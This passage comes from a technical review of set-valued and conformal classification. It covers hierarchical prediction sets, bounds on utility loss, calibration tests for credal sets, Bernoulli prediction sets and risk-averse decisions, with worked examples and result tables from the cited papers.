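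Without rejection, flat and hierarchical classifiers were about equally accurate on the mouse and human data, but the hierarchical ones were less accurate on the two fly data sets. The hierarchy for the fly data came from an anatomical ontology, and Theunissen and colleagues suspect that it doesn't reflect how similar the cells' gene activity is. They did not test whether rejection detects cell types missing from the training data.

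The suitable threshold also varied a lot between classifiers, so Theunissen and colleagues advise users to plot accuracy against the rejection rate before choosing a threshold.

### Letting held-out data set the threshold

The 2026 paper by Mortier and colleagues uses split conformal prediction to choose the threshold, which guarantees marginal coverage. Its first algorithm climbs the hierarchy from the most probable label in the same way. With the eight probabilities above, the set's probability rises from 0.34 for {1} to 0.49 for {1, 2}, 0.54 for {1, 2, 3, 4} and 1 for the root. If the threshold is 0.7, the algorithm returns all eight labels.

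The second algorithm allows up to r nodes. It takes the labels in order of probability and, at each step, finds the smallest set of at most r nodes that contains the new label and the previous set. With r = 2, the sequence starts with {1}, {1, 5} and {1, 2, 5}, whose probabilities are 0.34, 0.61 and 0.76. At a threshold of 0.7, the algorithm returns {1, 2, 5}.

To calibrate the threshold, the method runs through the same sequence for each held-out case and records the probability at which the set first contains the true label. For 90% coverage with 99 held-out cases, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these values. (The published pseudocode has "largest" here, but the paper's own formula requires the smallest.)

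The guarantee depends on the sets in a sequence being nested, so that each set contains the one before it. Every set after the first one that contains the true label also contains it. The position of that first set therefore gives each case a single score, and the usual ranking argument for split conformal prediction applies.

The smallest sets are not always nested. Let r = 3, and let the four most probable labels be 1, 3, 5 and 7. The smallest sets that contain them have six labels, either {1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8} or {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Suppose the first is more probable, so the method picks it. If label 2 is the next most probable label, the second set becomes the smallest choice, but switching to it would drop labels 6 and 8. To keep the sets nested, the method moves to a set of seven labels instead. The nesting guarantee can therefore make some sets larger than the node limit alone requires.

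The algorithm finds each set by working up from the leaves. For every node, it stores the best way to cover the relevant labels below with one, two or up to r nodes, then combines these solutions at the parent. The published pseudocode checks for nesting only at the root. If all the relevant labels lie in one branch, the stored solution for that branch may have dropped a label, leaving no valid set to return at the root. A safe implementation would check for nesting at every level.

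The method also needs randomisation, because the steps up a tree are coarse. In the one-node example, the probability jumps from 0.54 to 1 in the last step. If more than a tenth of the held-out cases need the root, a method without randomisation sets its threshold for 90% coverage at 1, and practically every input gets all the labels. On PlantCLEF, the one-node method without randomisation returned 998.9 of the 1,000 species on average and always included the correct one. The randomised version records a random point between the probabilities before and after the jump, and for a new input it uses a random number to decide whether to take the last step. This brings coverage down to 90%, but two identical photographs can get very different answers.

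### Shallow hierarchies

The table shows the average number of labels per set at 90% coverage. The methods in the last two columns ignore the hierarchy. One uses a randomised running total of the probabilities, which is close to how the hierarchical methods work, and the other uses a cut-off on each label's own probability.

| Data set | Labels | One node | Up to three nodes | No limit, running total | No limit, cut-off |
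| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlantCLEF 2015 | 1,000 | 520.9 | 389.7 | 44.1 | 25.5 |
| Caltech-256 (images) | 256 | 44.69 | 20.30 | 3.64 | 1.93 |
| DBpedia (text) | 219 | 26.62 | 17.71 | 11.33 | 0.93 |
| Caltech-101 (images) | 97 | 4.40 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| Mouse brain cells | 93 | 4.86 | 2.18 | 1.69 | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 10 | 3.90 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 1.47 |

(Averages below one are possible because some sets are empty.)

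Neither kind of answer is very useful on PlantCLEF. With three nodes, an answer still contains about 390 species on average, while the cut-off method's answers average 25.5 species but spread them over about 24 nodes. Lifting the node limit while keeping a running total reduces the average from 389.7 to 44.1 species, and the change of score accounts for the rest of the difference.

The plant tree has only three levels below the root: family, genus and species. Species from different families share no node except the root, so three nodes below the root can cover at most three families. If the set has to include a species from a fourth, it must include all 1,000 species. This explains why the three-node method used only 1.6 nodes on average. The method can work very well when the likely species come from no more than three families. For a photograph of bird's-foot trefoil, *Lotus corniculatus*,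 one node gave all 1,000 species, while three nodes gave the trefoil, a wild tulip and lesser celandine, which all have yellow flowers.

These jumps also make coverage uneven. The root always contains the true label, so the smaller sets can miss it more often without bringing the average below 90%. If half of the photographs got the complete list, the sets for the other half would need to contain the true label only 80% of the time. Mortier and colleagues checked whether larger sets contained the true label more often. For the one-node method, the correlation was 0.34 on PlantCLEF, compared with 0.06 to 0.14 on the other data sets.

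A deeper tree would make the jumps smaller if its extra groups brought together classes that the classifier confuses. A higher r would also help, but would make the answers harder to read. The case for any limit is weaker on the other five data sets, because the cut-off method already needed fewer than two nodes on average. On Caltech-256, limiting the answer to three nodes made the average set ten times as large and reduced the average number of nodes only from 1.9 to 1.5.

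### Labels with several parents

Many hierarchies are not trees, because a class can have more than one parent, as pneumonia is both an infection and a lung disease. Mortier and colleagues leave such structures to future work, but other groups have begun to deal with them.

Nesting is harder to maintain when a node has several parents, because moving up the hierarchy can switch branches and drop labels from the set. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) restores nesting by adding more branches, which can make the set larger. Zhang and colleagues do not require nesting and instead find, for a given threshold, the smallest set of labels that reaches it with at most m nodes. They then use held-out data to test a list of thresholds, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first that fails.

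The nodes of a hierarchy can also be intervals of years instead of classes. One example asked when a building called 7 Lincoln Square was completed, and the correct answer was 1979. Ordinary conformal prediction gave six separate years. At an error rate of 0.1, a single interval had to run from 1979 to 2019, while four intervals narrowed this to 1979, 1997, 2007 and 2015–2019.

den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, replace the fixed node limit with a cost, the number of nodes plus a constant times the number of labels, so that the number of nodes can vary with the input. On ImageNet, with a coverage target of 98%, ordinary conformal prediction returned 11 labels on average. Their method returned 3.7 nodes, which together covered about 86 labels.

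In a small study with 500 random samples from ImageNet and DBpedia, annotators preferred the hierarchical answer in 71% of cases on ImageNet and 57% on DBpedia. However, the annotators were the paper's own authors and could usually tell which answer came from their method, so it is still unclear whether doctors or botanists would choose four names covering 86 labels over a plain list of 11.

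## Coverage guarantees and unreliable probabilities

The case for utility maximisation, with or without a hierarchy, depends on the utility reflecting what the user wants and the class probabilities being accurate. If both conditions hold, no set has a higher expected utility for a given input than the one that utility maximisation selects. Conformal prediction assumes only that the data are exchangeable, but it guarantees coverage only on average and does not limit the size of the set.

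Some conformal sets are empty. In the 2026 hierarchy experiments by Mortier and colleagues, the cut-off method returned an average of 0.92 labels per image on Caltech-101, so at least 8% of its sets contained no label. This happened because always returning the classifier's top label would have given 90.4% coverage, above the 90% target. The cut-off brought coverage down to 90% by excluding the top label where its probability was lowest.

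An empty set can't contain the true label, but it does warn the user that the input is unusual. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, note that filling each empty set with the most plausible label preserves coverage but removes this warning. The utility approach excludes empty sets by definition, and they would score zero anyway. When the classifier is very unsure, this approach tends to return more labels instead.

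### When the probabilities are wrong

An appendix to the 2021 paper by Mortier and colleagues limits how much utility a classifier can lose through inaccurate probabilities. Let P be the true class probabilities and Q the classifier's estimates. Let S be the best set under P and T the best set under Q, and write U(S, P) for the expected utility of S under P. The classifier returns T, so it loses U(S, P) − U(T, P). Since T is the best set under Q, the difference U(T, Q) − U(S, Q) is never negative, and adding it gives

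lost utility ≤ [U(S, P) − U(S, Q)] + [U(T, Q) − U(T, P)].

Each bracket is the difference between one set's expected utility under the true probabilities and under the estimated ones. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so neither bracket can exceed the sum of the absolute probability errors over all labels. The lost utility is therefore at most twice that sum.

Since the loss can never exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once the summed error reaches one half. With many labels that doesn't take much: an average error of 0.00005 on each of 12,000 labels adds up to 0.6. (The bound can be halved. Both lists of probabilities sum to one, so the overestimates and underestimates are equal in total, and the probability of any one set is off by at most half the summed error.)

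The actual loss can be much smaller than the published bound. Suppose that the patient with estimated probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.1 for C really has a probability of 0.3 for each, and that the other estimates are correct. The summed error is 0.4, so the bound is 0.8. Under F1, the classifier returns {A, B}, which has a true expected utility of 0.40. The best set, {A, B, C}, has 0.45, so the loss is 0.05.

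In their 2021 experiments, Mortier and colleagues compared their rule with simpler ones on ten data sets, using the same class probabilities for every method. They found that their rule was generally among the best and that the differences were small, which they attributed to the shared probabilities. The table shows the average F5 utility, multiplied by 100, on five of the data sets. The rule in the first column maximises expected F5, and the running total uses a threshold tuned on validation data.

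| Data set | F5 rule | Running total | Top five labels | Conformal, ε = 0.01 | Conformal, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALOI.BIN | 98.04 | 94.14 | 86.03 | 98.00 | 96.18 |
| Caltech-256 | 89.06 | 85.59 | 81.31 | 75.23 | 87.80 |
| DBpedia | 91.91 | 93.88 | 85.56 | 89.84 | 89.35 |
| LSHTC1 | 54.02 | 41.36 | 55.50 | 6.32 | 29.59 |
| DMOZ | 39.76 | 17.54 | 53.49 | 2.99 | 13.30 |

The F5 rule had the best F5 score on four of the ten data sets and was within two points of the best on five others. On the remaining one, DMOZ, which has almost 12,000 labels, it scored almost 14 points lower than simply returning the top five labels.

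Mortier and colleagues do not discuss this result, but it suggests that the classifier's probabilities were inaccurate. With accurate probabilities, the F5 rule would score at least as well on average as any other rule, and a gap of 14 points over 38,340 test cases is far too large to be chance. The sets must also have been too large. Each included the most probable label, which was correct 40.41% of the time, so only the penalty for extra labels can have lowered the score below 40.41%. The classifier apparently assigned too much probability to labels it ranked low. One possible cause is that Mortier and colleagues set small weights in the DMOZ and LSHTC1 models to zero to save memory or time, but they did not test how this affected the probabilities.

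Mortier and colleagues attribute the low conformal scores instead to the very large sets that conformal prediction needs with so many labels, since it aims for coverage rather than utility. A set that contains the true label must have about 840 labels to get an F5 score as low as 0.03. Large sets alone aren't evidence of poor probabilities, because a classifier whose first choice is right only 40% of the time may need them to reach 99% coverage even if its probabilities are accurate.

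### Testing a set of probabilities

Inaccurate probabilities would do less harm if the classifier also indicated how far to trust them. The 2021 framework can't do this because it covers only aleatoric uncertainty. A credal set also represents epistemic uncertainty by replacing the single list of class probabilities with a set of possible lists. One common way to build it is to train an ensemble of, say, ten neural networks from different random starting points and take every weighted average of their predictions. The more the networks disagree, the larger the credal set, which indicates higher epistemic uncertainty.

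A credal set is valid if it contains the true class probabilities. Validity is hard to check because most data sets record only one label for each input. A hospital knows which disease a patient had, but not how often each disease occurs among patients exactly like her. Waegeman's group therefore tests for calibration, a weaker property. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that labels with a predicted probability of 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time.

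Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, call a credal set calibrated if at least one weighted average of the classifiers is calibrated. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose weights at random and treat the resulting average as the true probabilities.
2. Draw artificial labels from these probabilities and measure the calibration error, which won't be exactly zero in a finite sample.
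3. Repeat this many times to find out how large an error chance alone can produce.
4. Find the weights with the lowest calibration error on the real labels. If even this error is larger than chance would plausibly produce, reject the credal set.

They applied the test to ten combinations of data set and network design. Single networks failed in nine. Ensembles of ten networks failed in only one when the test covered just the top label's probability, but in six when it covered every label's probability. The stricter check matters more for set-valued prediction, because the lower-ranked probabilities determine how many labels to return.

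The choice of weights also made a large difference. For one ensemble on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the calibration error was 0.168 with the plain average and 0.015 with the best weights. The plain average can therefore give poor probabilities even when the credal set passes the test.

The 2023 test uses the same weights for every input. But one network may be better on photographs of animals and another on photographs of vehicles, so a rejection doesn't prove that the credal set misses the true probabilities. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, let the weights vary with the input. They train a small neural network to choose the weights, then test the resulting probabilities on separate data. They also found that the 2023 test was usually too conservative, meaning that it rejected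 calibrated sets less often than its chosen error rate allowed and could miss uncalibrated ones.

In simulations, the new test stayed closer to the chosen error rate and was generally better at detecting uncalibrated sets. But it sometimes rejected calibrated sets too often because its learned weights were not the best for the new data. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the result depended strongly on how the test measured calibration error. The test rejected more often on CIFAR-100. Ensembles of separately trained networks did better than dropout networks, which produce several predictions from one network by switching off random parts.

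Passing either test does not show that a credal set is valid. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency of each class. This classifier is perfectly calibrated. If 10% of a clinic's patients have influenza, it gives every patient a 0.1 probability of having it, whatever their symptoms. A credal set containing only that prediction would be calibrated but would miss the true probabilities of almost every patient.

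### Bernoulli prediction sets

A valid credal set can provide the conditional coverage that ordinary conformal prediction lacks. Javanmardi and colleagues give an example in which label A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. The set {A, B} then contains the true label with a probability of at least 0.9, because the probability of C is at most 0.1.

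Their general method, Bernoulli prediction sets, gives each label an inclusion probability and uses a separate random draw to decide whether to include it. The expected size of the set is the sum of these probabilities. Its coverage under a given list of class probabilities is the sum, over all labels, of the inclusion probability times the class probability. The method chooses the inclusion probabilities that minimize the expected size while keeping coverage at or above the target for every list in the credal set.

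The coverage requirement must hold for infinitely many lists of probabilities, but for an ensemble it is enough to check the members' predictions. Every other list is a weighted average of these, so its coverage is the same weighted average of their coverages and can't be lower than the lowest of them. The problem then becomes a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

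Suppose that two networks predict the following probabilities and the target is 80% coverage:

| Label | Network 1 | Network 2 | Inclusion probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The coverage is 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.8 under both networks, and the expected set size is two labels. Without random draws, the set would need all three labels, because the probability of {A, B} is only 0.7 under network 2, as is that of {A, C} under network 1. As with the randomised hierarchical sets, identical inputs can get different predictions.

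If more training data bring network 2 closer to network 1, so that it predicts 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the best inclusion probabilities become 1, 0.8 and 0, and the expected size falls to 1.8. If both networks predict 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it falls to about 1.67. In general, replacing a credal set with a subset of it can't increase the expected size, because every solution for the larger set also works for the smaller one. Averaging the networks first removes this guarantee. In an example from Javanmardi and colleagues, a smaller credal set reduced the expected size of the Bernoulli set from 2.49 to 2.28, but increased that of a running-total rule based on the average from 2 to 2.23.

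These sets can also be empty. If nothing is known about two labels and the target coverage is 90%, each label must be included with probability 0.9, and one draw in a hundred excludes both.

The guarantee holds for every input only if the credal set is always valid, which Javanmardi and colleagues consider unrealistic. If it is valid for at least 80% of inputs, the method guarantees the target coverage for at least 80% of inputs. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with credal sets that had their own validity guarantee. With 80% validity, 93% of the images reached 90% coverage, and the prediction sets contained 1.72 labels on average. Raising validity to 90% increased that share to 97%, but the average prediction set grew to 6.55 of the ten labels.

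When it is not known whether the credal set is valid, the method needs calibration. Calibration raises the coverage required under the credal set until enough held-out cases reach the target under their true class probabilities. The table shows the results for ensembles, where the goal was for 90% of inputs to have at least 90% coverage. The task in ChaosNLI is to classify how two sentences are logically related, and QualityMRI contains medical scans.

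| | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | ChaosNLI (3 labels) | QualityMRI (2 labels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs that reached the target, no calibration | 52% | 61% | 33% |
| Inputs that reached the target, calibrated | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| Average set size, no calibration | 1.09 | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| Average set size, calibrated | 1.45 | 2.40 | 1.93 |

The uncalibrated sets for CIFAR-10 had a marginal coverage of exactly 90%, but barely half of the individual images reached 90% coverage. Calibration corrected this and made the sets modestly larger. On QualityMRI, however, the calibrated sets nearly always contained both labels, which makes them almost useless.

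Even after calibration, one input in ten may fall short, and these could all be hard cases.

Calibration also requires held-out cases with known class probabilities. Javanmardi and colleagues used data sets in which several people had labelled each input, and treated each label's share of the votes as its true probability. They say that tens to a few hundred such cases are often enough. When they used ordinary single labels instead, the share of inputs that reached the target was still 90% on ChaosNLI, but it was only 77% on QualityMRI and 52% on CIFAR-10, where it was no better than without calibration.

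Votes may be a reasonable standard for the meaning of a sentence, but they are less convincing for diagnosis, because the share of doctors who suspect a disease is not the probability that the patient has it.

### Sets for cautious decisions

Another argument for coverage starts from what people do with a set. Simeone considers, for example, a doctor whose utility depends on the chosen treatment and the patient's true disease. The 2021 utility, by contrast, scores the set itself. To maximise average utility, the doctor needs the class probabilities. But a risk-averse doctor may prefer to maximise the utility that a treatment achieves with at least 90% probability (its value-at-risk). A suitable set with 90% conditional coverage is enough for this.

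The doctor finds each treatment's worst result among the diseases in the set, then chooses the treatment whose worst result is best. The set contains the true disease with a probability of at least 0.9, so the patient does at least that well with a probability of at least 0.9. The doctor will choose the treatment with the highest value-at-risk if the set consists of all diseases for which that treatment achieves at least its value-at-risk.

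This supports coverage as a goal, but it doesn't make every conformal set a good basis for decisions. Any set with conditional coverage provides some guarantee, but the best guarantee requires a set designed around the available treatments, and finding that set exactly again requires the class probabilities. Conformal prediction normally offers only marginal coverage. Kiyani and colleagues proved a related result for marginal coverage in 2025, with an objective that averages guaranteed utilities over inputs.

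Value-at-risk can also lead to different choices from expected utility. Suppose that diseases A, B and C have a total probability of 0.9. One drug has a utility of 6 for these three diseases and −100 for D and E, while a safer drug has a utility of 4 for all five. The first drug has the higher value-at-risk, 6 against 4, and would even if its utility for D and E were −1,000. But its expected utility is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6, so a doctor who cares about the average would choose the safer drug.

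Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, make this objection to the rule that Kiyani and colleagues support. They keep the prediction set but minimise the expected loss under the worst probabilities consistent with its coverage. For each action, this expected loss equals the worst loss inside the set, plus a penalty if a disease outside it could do more harm. The penalty is the error rate times the difference between the two worst losses. For the first drug and the set {A, B, C}, it is 0.1 × 106 = 10.6, enough to make the safer drug the better choice. In their experiments on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical decisions, the method made fewer critical mistakes than the purely worst-case rule, especially when errors outside the set led to large losses.
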